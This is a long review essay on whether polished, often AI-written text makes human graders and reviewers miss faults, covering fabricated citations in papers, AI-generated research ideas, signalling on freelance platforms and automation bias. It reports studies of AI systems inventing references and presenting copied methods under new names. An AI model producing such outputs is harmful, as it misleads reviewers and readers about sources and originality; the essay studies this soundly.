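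The true number may be much higher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) and one of journal articles. They measured how many references were untraceable before language models came into wide use and attributed any later increase to AI, without judging whether each untraceable reference was fake. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone.

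The two audits disagree about how many fabricated references appear in journal articles. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August 2025 in PubMed Central, the archive Topaz's team also used. That is twice as many in one month as Topaz's team found in three years. The difference probably comes from the methods. Topaz's team started from each reference's identifier, a code that should lead to the paper, so it would have missed fakes that had none. Zhao and colleagues could count those fakes, but their estimate may also include real works that databases now cover less well. Both audits found a steep rise from 2024, so the trend is more certain than the total.

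Some suspicious references don't come from chatbots. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education and found that most of the suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants. Only 30, in 14 papers, were fabrications. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security and found invalid references in 1.61 percent of the papers from 2025. The average for 2020 to 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT, was already 0.89 percent.

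These counts also leave out the fakes that somebody caught. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which studied papers at six conferences on language processing, notes that rejected papers and their reviews are mostly not public. Zhao and colleagues partly filled this gap with data on 30,981 manuscripts that moderators at the preprint server arXiv had rejected. Fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in these manuscripts as in the accepted ones. Moderators still let through an estimated 78.8 percent of the fabricated references, since they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues then followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained after peer review.

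### Did the fakes look convincing, or did nobody check?

Polish could explain why reviewers miss a fake reference if they read it and it looks right, but not if they never look at the reference list.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, argues that fabricated references get past reviewers because they look right in several ways at once. He classified 100 that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had found in 53 papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted the papers in 2025 after three to five experts reviewed each one. Most of the references were complete inventions. Others attached real authors' names to the wrong paper, or gave a working link to an unrelated one, so a reviewer who clicked it might be satisfied too soon.

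Some of the fake references Ansari collected wouldn't have fooled anyone who read them. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another listed John Smith and Jane Doe. These passed the same reviewers as the convincing fakes, which suggests that many reviewers hadn't read the reference list. Ansari had no sample of fakes that reviewers had caught, so he couldn't test whether the more convincing ones survive more often.

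In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 76.7 percent of the reviewers said they didn't examine references thoroughly. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews with 12 reviewers and a survey of 203 researchers, also found that reviewers check selectively, depending on the type of citation. This is understandable, since Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand, and a single paper may have 50.

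The authors had an earlier chance to catch the fakes, and there is some evidence that polish affected them. In an experiment, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters, or roughly ten words, in the AI-written abstracts, which they thought were closer to being ready to submit. Less experienced authors appeared to mistake fluency for quality. The difference is small, though, and the AI abstracts may have needed less editing. In field data, Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited fabricated work had far fewer earlier publications than comparable authors. This fits the same pattern, but it could also mean that newcomers use AI more or know the literature less well.

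Fabricated references show that several experts can miss the same easily checked fault. They are weaker evidence that polish is to blame, because reviewers pay little attention to a reference list whether it is tidy or not. A study could test this by planting both neat and messy fake references in manuscripts and counting how many of each reviewers find.

### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

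Reviewers who ignore a paper's reference list will usually still read its main idea. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford studied whether experts can judge such ideas, and took unusual care to remove differences in writing style.

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, for $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus. A system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of the same topics, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest. One of the researchers who ran the study picked a third set by hand from the AI ideas. Then 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from, and spent about half an hour on each review.

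People and the AI system filled in the same template, with sections for the problem, the method, the experiments and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and Si checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right 50 percent of the time.

The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of ten) and somewhat more exciting. Scores for feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality did not clearly differ.

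Because of the rewriting, smoother grammar or a more confident tone can't easily explain the higher novelty scores, but length still could. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ideas 902, and the rewriting aimed to keep all the content, so it was unlikely to close that gap. The extra words may have added useful detail or only seemed to. The human ideas were also weaker than they might have been, since most of the writers came up with theirs on the spot and, on average, placed them at about the top 43 percent of ideas they had worked on.

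In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas were good by having researchers carry them out. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from an AI or a human.

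The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas, out of ten, before and after the work.

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score was based on how well the expert reviewers expected an idea to work in the first study, and on the actual results in the second. The reviewers had scored the AI ideas more than a point higher than the human ones. After the experiments, the AI ideas' effectiveness score fell by almost two points, while the human ideas' score barely fell. On all four measures, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

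When Si and colleagues treated each idea as one data point, the final differences between the human and AI ideas were not significant on any measure, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better in the end. The differences were significant on every measure except novelty when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent tests of whether AI ideas work. The evidence is stronger that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

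Part of the drop may be luck. Across the whole first study, expected effectiveness averaged about 5.5 for the AI ideas and 5.1 for the human ideas, so the AI ideas that people carried out had started with unusually high scores and the human ones with unusually low scores. Reviewers in that study agreed with one another only a little more than by chance, and scores that noisy tend to move back towards the average when measured again. If both groups had returned fully to these averages, that would account for about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between their drops in effectiveness, leaving about one point unexplained.

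Changes to the ideas explain little of the larger drop for AI ideas. The AI system tended to propose studies with human participants, which excited reviewers but cost too much to run. For example, one idea for adapting answers to different cultures called for ratings from native speakers. A reviewer had praised this as a possible major contribution, but the researcher who carried out the idea used a language model for the ratings instead. Six AI ideas lost a human study in this way. When Si and colleagues excluded all six, the drop was still significantly larger for AI ideas.

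The reviewers' focus seems to have mattered more. In the first study, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. In the second, they commented much more on missing comparisons with other methods, poor choices of metric and high computing costs. A careful reader could have found some of these faults in the original proposals, such as a plan to compare a new method only with the simplest alternatives, or one that would be expensive to run. But it would be unfair to call reviewers lenient for guessing wrong about whether a method would beat the alternatives, since they couldn't know that from the proposal.

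For that reason, the two studies don't measure missed faults as directly as Atlassian's experiment did. They suggest that content can mislead even after someone standardises the prose. An idea with a clever name, a sensible motivation and an ambitious list of experiments seems substantial until somebody tries it. Standardising the warehouse memo's style might remove its crisp sentences, but the analysis would still appear complete even though it omits the lease penalty.

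### Experts who went looking for copying

Novelty was the AI ideas' clearest advantage, and people can check it without running an experiment, by finding out whether the idea already exists. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the source.

The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si's published code, on topics the experts knew well. Four were examples Si's team had released, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, another automated research system. The experts scored each document from one (completely original) to five (a method that matched one or two existing papers step by step). A four meant the document took a significant part of its method from two or three earlier papers without credit.

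Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of four and five as plagiarism and asked the supposed sources' authors to confirm these cases. On that basis, 24 percent of the documents were plagiarised, or 36 percent including the cases where they couldn't reach the authors.

One of the four examples from Si's team proposed a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answer. The method matched one in a 2023 paper point by point, but under new names. For instance, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs, but according to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in Si's study had not identified the copying. Rewriting the proposal in a common style would not have helped those reviewers, because it would have kept the new terms.

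Si's reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that an idea wasn't new. But they also had to judge how exciting, feasible and effective each idea was, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's experts had only one kind of fault to look for and good reason to expect it.

That expectation could have made the experts too suspicious. Judging by the published scores, the original papers' authors assessed 18 of the accusations and lowered six to a score that no longer counted as plagiarism. The confirmed figure already reflects those reductions, though authors may also be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. A bigger limitation is that Gupta and Pruthi gave the experts no proposals written by people. Human researchers also reinvent existing methods without citing them, so the study can't show that AI proposals do this more often, or that reviewers are more likely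 to miss it in AI proposals.

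## Why would polish raise marks?

The logistics expert gave the fluent warehouse memo 6.4 when the rubric justified only 5.4. Psychologists and economists have suggested at least four reasons for such a gap. She may find the memo easy to read and mistake that ease for truth. Her good impression of the prose may spread to the analysis. She may infer that someone who writes this carefully also read the lease carefully. Or she may judge the writing, which she can do at a glance, because checking the lease is too slow.

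More than one of these explanations could be true at once, but it matters which has the largest effect because they call for different remedies. If the expert is drawing conclusions about the author's care, telling her that a machine produced the prose in ten seconds should change her mind, but it wouldn't change how easy the memo is to read.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, explain how that feeling could affect what people believe. Familiar material is easier to process than new material, so when a claim feels easy, people assume they have met it before. They then infer that other people probably believe it, and that it therefore probably has some truth to it. People also examine a claim less closely when it feels easy.

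This is reasonable when the ease comes from familiarity, but it can also come from features unrelated to the claim. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, demonstrated the effect by showing 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours on a white background. The students judged 32 statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They called statements in clearly visible colours true more often than chance, and statements in fainter colours true at about the chance rate.

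The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement has nearly four times as much effect on whether people believe it. The students also had little other information, at least about the obscure cities. Someone who has never heard of Osorno can only guess where it is, whereas the logistics expert has a whole memo to work with.

A grader has to notice faults as well as decide what to believe, and Song and Schwarz tested whether a text's font affects how often people notice them. They asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although the Bible story is about Noah. The instructions warned that some questions might be faulty and told students to answer those with "can't say". In black Arial, 15 of 17 students missed the fault and answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 in a grey script that was harder to read. A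 second experiment asked 60 students what had swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah), and 47 percent missed the fault in the easy font, compared with 23 percent in the hard one.

The hard font also made students less accurate on a question that contained no error, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88 percent correctly answered Switzerland in the easy font, compared with 53 percent in the hard one. Song and Schwarz conclude that difficulty makes people distrust the first answer that comes to mind, whether it is right or wrong. A grader who reacted the same way would catch more faults in a rough memo but would also doubt more of its sound claims.

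Studies of handwriting come closer to real marking. The blog post *Was mom right?* reprints the abstract of three experiments in which graders rated legible handwritten essays above less legible ones. The researchers attributed this bias to fluency, but found that graders could avoid it. Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, also describe the bias as systematic. Part of it may have a simpler explanation, since graders can't give credit for words they can't read.

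Teachers may also penalise bad handwriting on purpose. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print*, 53 teachers marked compositions that impartial experts had given 80 percent. The copies differed in legibility, writing tool, and decoration such as colour and underlining. The teachers let a feature affect the mark only when they considered it relevant and fair. A feeling of ease alone wouldn't explain this selectivity. The teachers seem to have chosen their own weight for polish in the formula for a mark.

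### Do hard-to-read fonts make people think?

If ease makes readers careless, making a text harder to read should make them more careful, and in 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported evidence that it does. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Students who read the puzzles in a normal font solved 1.90 on average, while those who read them in small, pale italics solved 2.45.

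*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 people, the average number of correct answers was 1.43 in normal fonts and 1.42 in hard-to-read ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers in the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, which excludes an effect as large as the original.

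Meyer and colleagues also found that a single puzzle, about machines making widgets, had produced the entire original effect. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, compared with half of another 300 Princeton students. The normal font probably looked bad because those 20 students happened to do badly on that puzzle.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether hard-to-read fonts help only people who can solve the puzzles when they think longer, as defenders of the idea had suggested. After the first attempt, they told some participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. The font had made no difference to the first attempts of the 2,145 who could then solve all three puzzles.

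They also asked the Moses question of 539 people waiting for a firework display in Boston. The share answering "two" was 69 percent in the normal font and 66 percent in the hard font, a difference that could easily be chance. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they hadn't warned anyone to watch for faulty questions. A grader is much like the students who were warned, so the Boston result doesn't fully refute the original. But the original's first experiment had only 32 participants, and I would give more weight to a sample of 539.

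Korn, Ries and colleagues had mixed results with a different test, which measured the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same options are worded. Hard-to-read fonts had no reliable influence on it among 158 people in a laboratory or 271 online, but reduced it in a preregistered online study of 732 people.

Overall, the evidence that difficulty improves reasoning is weak. Reber and Schwarz's finding about belief is a separate claim, and the puzzles don't refute it. But changing colours or fonts is very different from having a language model rewrite a memo, which changes the vocabulary, the sentences and the order of the argument. Any of these changes can make the text harder or easier to read.

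### A good impression that spreads

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying the ratings that army officers gave their men. The officers rated physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, yet the ratings correlated more closely than Thorndike thought the qualities could. He concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

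Thorndike had no independent measure of the men, so he couldn't rule out that the fitter ones were better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the Belgian instructor avoided that problem, because both groups of students rated the same man's looks and accent.

If a halo effect explains the fluent memo's extra marks, polish should raise scores for qualities it can't have improved, such as whether the figures are right. Wu and Aji's results fit this prediction only loosely. Their crowd workers rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as correct ones, but both kinds of answer were equally well written, so the workers may simply not have checked. Hosking and colleagues' results fit better, since crowd workers found fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, even though the assertive answers contained more.

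Nisbett and Wilson's result may also carry over poorly to documents. Their students had no standard for the right accent, so their liking for the instructor could decide how they rated it, whereas the expert can check her impression of a lease by reading it. Even where there is clearly a halo effect, the term only describes the pattern in the marks. A good impression could raise the other marks because the text felt easy to read, or because the grader made a reasonable guess about the author.

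### Polish as evidence of care

Economists have a detailed account of when such a guess is reasonable. It goes back to Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that education can help people get jobs even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as abler people find it easier to get. The same logic applies to writing.

Suppose some of the retailer's analysts are careful and others are careless, and the reader of a memo can't tell which kind wrote it. A careful analyst can polish her memo in three hours, because she already understands the material. A careless one would need ten. Each of them would give up six hours to be taken for careful. The careful analyst therefore polishes her memo and the careless one doesn't bother. Polish separates the two as long as:

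cost to the careful < reward for seeming careful < cost to the careless

A reader who trusts a polished memo more is reasoning correctly even if the polish doesn't improve the analysis, because only careful analysts find it worthwhile to produce one.

If both analysts now have a language model that does the polishing in ten minutes, the reward exceeds the effort for both of them. Both therefore polish, and the reader can no longer tell them apart.

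In real life the separation was never perfect, so it helps to use probabilities. Say half the analysts are careful, and that before language models 80 percent of the careful ones and 20 percent of the careless ones produced polished memos. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a polished memo came from a careful analyst was:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

If the shares rise to 95 and 90 percent, the same calculation gives 0.51, barely better than chance. A reader who formed her habits before the rise and still assumes 0.80 will be far too trusting.

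*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) develops a fuller version in which companies sell the assistance. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they adopt it sooner, and for a while they can improve a cover letter with less effort than a stronger applicant who still writes without it. The stronger applicant then has to write a much better letter to stand out, or offer evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. The companies selling the assistance can profit while total welfare falls, even if employers still identify the best applicants, because applicants put more into impressing them. The model is theoretical, so it shows only what could happen under its assumptions.

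### What happened to cover letters

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the idea on Freelancer, an online marketplace where workers bid for short jobs and write a brief proposal with each bid. They used about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

A language model scored the proposals on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring to the job, such as whether the worker had evidently read the post, and these counted double. The other four were more general and included correct grammar and a professional tone. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

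Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. Bids averaged about $149, so this was a considerable amount for a minute or two of writing. Employers had good reason to care about proposal quality, because workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a better one and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among workers who were hired, those whose proposals scored one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to receive five stars.

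By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen to $14.85, and proposals no longer predicted five-star ratings. The time a worker spent still predicted them, but employers couldn't see it. Proposals from the marketplace's own AI tool averaged 11.88 on a scale from 0 to 18, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among workers who used the tool, those who took more time tended to submit lower-scoring proposals.

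Employers had therefore adjusted, but perhaps not fully, because they were still paying something for a quality that no longer predicted results. The remaining premium looks like the old habit, but it could also reflect benefits that star ratings miss, such as a worker being pleasant to deal with. Only hired workers receive ratings, which makes the link between proposals and results hard to measure in either period.

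Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the earlier market to simulate proposals losing all value as a signal. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Total losses are small, about 1 percent, partly because workers no longer spend effort on proposals and the less able workers who get hired tend to have lower costs of doing the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same marketplace in the months around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023 and found no change in overall hiring or job completion. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which is about who gets hired and assumes that proposals no longer carry any signal.

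Before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they paid for the general criteria, including grammar and tone. This makes sense because a worker can send the same flawless letter to a hundred employers. The study is good evidence that easily produced text can ruin a written signal, but much weaker evidence that correct, fluent prose was ever a valuable signal in that market.

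### Complex prose in scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied writing style in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They flagged a paper as AI-assisted when the words in its abstract resembled those GPT-3.5 used when rewriting older abstracts. By this measure, authors who started using AI went on to post 36 to 60 percent more papers than similar authors who hadn't, depending on the archive.

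Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of papers' writing by sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, the more complex ones were less likely to be published. The researchers found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and again when they looked at promotional language instead of complexity.

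They conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Complex prose does seem to have stopped indicating quality, but the evidence that it disguises weak research is less clear. Publication decisions and review scores are marks from human graders, so if complex prose had fooled the reviewers, the complex AI-assisted papers should have done well. Many reviewers apparently saw through the prose, or disliked it. We can't tell which from the study, because its only measure of quality is the reviewers' opinions.

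Authors who rely most on AI may also write the most complex abstracts and the weakest papers, even if the prose influences no one. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't causal and that their detector misses people who thoroughly edit the AI's text. Their data end in mid-2024, before much more capable models arrived.

Losing polish as a signal has some advantages. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43 to 89 percent after adopting AI, compared with 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. In Spence's account, a signal works when it is easier to produce for people whose work is good. Scientists writing in a second language found polished English hard to produce however good their research was, so reviewers who relied on it were probably underrating some strong papers.

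### Answering an easier question

The expert may be answering an easier question than the one she was set, rather than drawing the inference that the signalling account describes. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people who face a hard question often do this without noticing, and they called it attribute substitution. To decide whether the closure plan is sound, the expert would have to find the lease, read the termination clause and work out the cost. She needs only a minute to decide whether the memo reads like a sound plan, and she may grade it on that instead.

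Meyer and colleagues describe an example from American football betting in an appendix. Bookmakers set a "spread", the number of points by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay. Favourites have historically been no more likely than underdogs to beat the spread, yet most gamblers back them. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson suggested in 2006 that gamblers answer the simpler question of which team will win. They also found that people backed the favourite less when the question was in a hard-to-read font, as if the difficulty had made them reconsider.

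Meyer and colleagues repeated that test with more than 12,000 bets. The share backing the favourite was 61.5 percent in the normal font and 60.0 percent in the hard one. That small difference appeared only when the question was about betting on the favourite. The wording of the question mattered much more. For three games, support for the favourite in the normal font was 10 to 22 percentage points lower among people asked about betting on the underdog than among those asked about betting on the favourite. A grader might likewise give a different verdict when asked whether a memo is sound than when asked what is wrong with it.

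If graders substitute polish for quality in their judgments, polish should matter most when the work is slow to check and graders are short of time or knowledge. The contrast between Hosking's hurried crowd workers and the headache specialists fits this, although the specialists had expert knowledge as well as more time.

The account is also hard to refute, because it doesn't specify which easier question people will choose. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators seem to have judged by length and the number of references. If another group had favoured short answers, one could say they had substituted brevity. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to name the substitute in advance and vary how long the real check takes.

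### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations differ most clearly in what ought to make the effect of polish go away.

| If polish raises marks because... | ...the effect should shrink when |
|---|---|
| the text is easy to read | the polished version takes more effort to read |
| a good impression spreads | different people mark the writing and the content |
| polish suggests a careful author | the grader knows that polishing took no effort |
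| polish suggests finished work | the grader knows that the work is a draft |
| checking the content is slow | the grader has the time and the means to check |

In Atlassian's experiment with the help-desk proposal, reviewers read the polished version more slowly and still flagged fewer flaws. This bears on two of these explanations. If ease of reading were the cause, reviewers should have read the polished version faster. By Song and Schwarz's reasoning, the extra difficulty should have made them more alert.

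Other evidence suggests that AI prose isn't especially easy to read. In all three archives that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, the AI-assisted papers had longer words and sentences than the rest. *More Versus Better* (2026), a report by the AI task force of the journal *Organization Science*, found that submissions had risen 42 percent since the release of ChatGPT while the quality of the writing had declined, and that AI-generated text accounted for nearly all of both changes. Fluency theorists can reply that their theory is about how easy a text feels, and that headings and bullet points might make a proposal feel manageable even when its sentences are hard to read. Reading speed is only a rough guide to that feeling.

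The effect of the "Early Draft" label is evidence for signalling. Once reviewers knew that the polished proposal was unfinished, they were as willing to criticise it as the rough one. They still thought that the author had worked hard, so that belief can't explain why they had criticised it less without the label. More likely, they had thought the work was nearly finished.

A single experiment can't settle this, especially as the label came with a request for feedback. Politeness may also have played a part, since people hesitate to tell a colleague that a finished proposal is misconceived, and a label that invites criticism removes the awkwardness. The label might have very little effect on a grader who marks anonymous reports, because she has no colleague to offend.

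### When polish starts to count against the work

If graders treat polish as a signal, their reaction to it should change, and could even reverse, as they learn who produces it. Suppose half of all analysts are careful, but they come to distrust AI prose and only 60 percent of them submit polished memos, while 90 percent of careless analysts do. The chance that a polished memo came from a careful analyst is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 percent, so a reader should trust it slightly less than the average memo.

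There are signs of this on Freelancer, where Cui and colleagues analysed 5.8 million bids from 2023 and measured how closely each cover letter matched the keywords in the job post. After the AI tool's launch, the correlation between this match and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, and the correlation with a job offer dropped below zero. The correlation with replies weakened more among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they knew what letters used to look like. Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but favour established workers.

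The tool helped the weakest letter-writers most. Workers who used to write well-matched letters gained less from it and spent more time editing its drafts. Workers who spent longer editing were more likely to get an offer, so some employers may have been able to tell an edited letter from an unedited one.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people can unlearn the tendency to judge easily processed statements as true. In *The differential effects of fluency* (2015), participants learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood, and they reversed their judgements more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. Graders might therefore unlearn their trust in AI polish fairly quickly if it works like colour contrast, but more slowly if it works because the phrasing is familiar.

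People also lose credit for effort when others know they used AI. In an experiment described in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, participants considered a hypothetical colleague much lazier if the colleague admitted using AI, even though the output was identical.

How fast graders adapt probably depends on whether they find out they were wrong. An employer on Freelancer learns within days whether the worker can do the job. A referee who accepts a weak paper may never learn that it was weak, and the logistics expert will learn about the lease penalty only if the retailer closes the warehouse.

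Treating polish as a bad sign can be as misleading as treating it as a good one, because some careful people write well and others use AI only to correct their English. On Freelancer, employers came to value a well-matched cover letter less, whether or not the worker had used the AI tool to write it.

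## Does knowing that a machine did the work make graders softer or harsher?

Employers on Freelancer usually had to guess which cover letters came from an AI tool, but graders often know because somebody has told them or because they asked a chatbot for the work themselves. That knowledge could lead a grader who trusts the machine to check less and miss faults, or lead one who looks down on machine writing to mark it too low.

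### Students who followed wrong advice

The best-known evidence of too much trust in automation is a flight simulation in which students missed events that a monitoring aid didn't announce. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 40 students who had the aid with 40 who didn't. Each student faced 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, while using a joystick to track a moving target.

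The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. The students could see from their other instruments that the instructions were wrong, and the researchers had warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they still followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

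They thought the aid could make mistakes, and guessed on average that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. Professional pilots also acted against their stated beliefs in another simulation that Aviation Today describes. Almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning wasn't enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

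Relying on the aid was sensible most of the time. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, five more than students without it.

In a further experiment with 144 students, adding a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but students missed just as many events. If the same holds for grading, two experts who both see an automated grader's verdict may catch few more of its mistakes than one would.

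### Teachers who corrected a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a test much closer to grading, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

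They also varied the number of right answers. With four right, the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was three points too harsh. With one right, the fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was three points too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks, which missed the fair mark by these average amounts:

| Suggested mark of 5 | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
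| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points (22 percent), after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and how generously they usually marked. The difference in raw averages was smaller, at 0.20 points (about 14 percent). When the suggestion was too lenient, the label had no significant effect on the remaining error. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of 0.3 points, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the suggestion was too harsh or too lenient.

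The teachers could work out the fair mark from the list, so they had the information to correct the suggestion. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining error was deference. Some teachers may have been reluctant to give a pupil 2 out of 10, whoever had suggested 5. The harmful effect of the AI label appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

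The teachers left more of the harsh error in place when it came from the AI, even though they rated the AI less able than the colleague. Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh AI seemed competent, and they attribute 73 percent of the label's effect to perceived ability. That is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The AI's were lower in both cases, although by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh, so if confidence in a grader's ability made teachers keep its marks, they should have kept more of the colleague's. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have fitted their opinions to what they had just done. The evidence for the effect of the label itself is stronger, because the researchers assigned the label at random.

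In this experiment, a pupil did the work and the machine only assessed it, as an automated grader might assess the warehouse memo. Teachers who deferred to the machine were harsher on the pupil. The result therefore isn't evidence that people go easy on machine-made work.

### Labels on the work itself

Researchers can find out how people treat machine-made work by keeping the text the same and changing only the label. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of those styles. For each style, 556 people compared GPT-4's version with the one in the book's English translation and chose the better match. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen language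 models did the same task.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the same three conditions with crowd workers. The workers compared Wikipedia introductions with AI rewrites, and compared news summaries and persuasive paragraphs written by humans with ones written by AI. Without labels, they could barely tell which text was human, and were wrong between 43 and 50 percent of the time.

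The table shows how often judges chose the text that AI actually wrote. The swing is the difference in that rate between swapped and correct labels, in percentage points.

| Judges and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Language models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Crowd workers, Wikipedia rewrites | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
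| Crowd workers, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| Crowd workers, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

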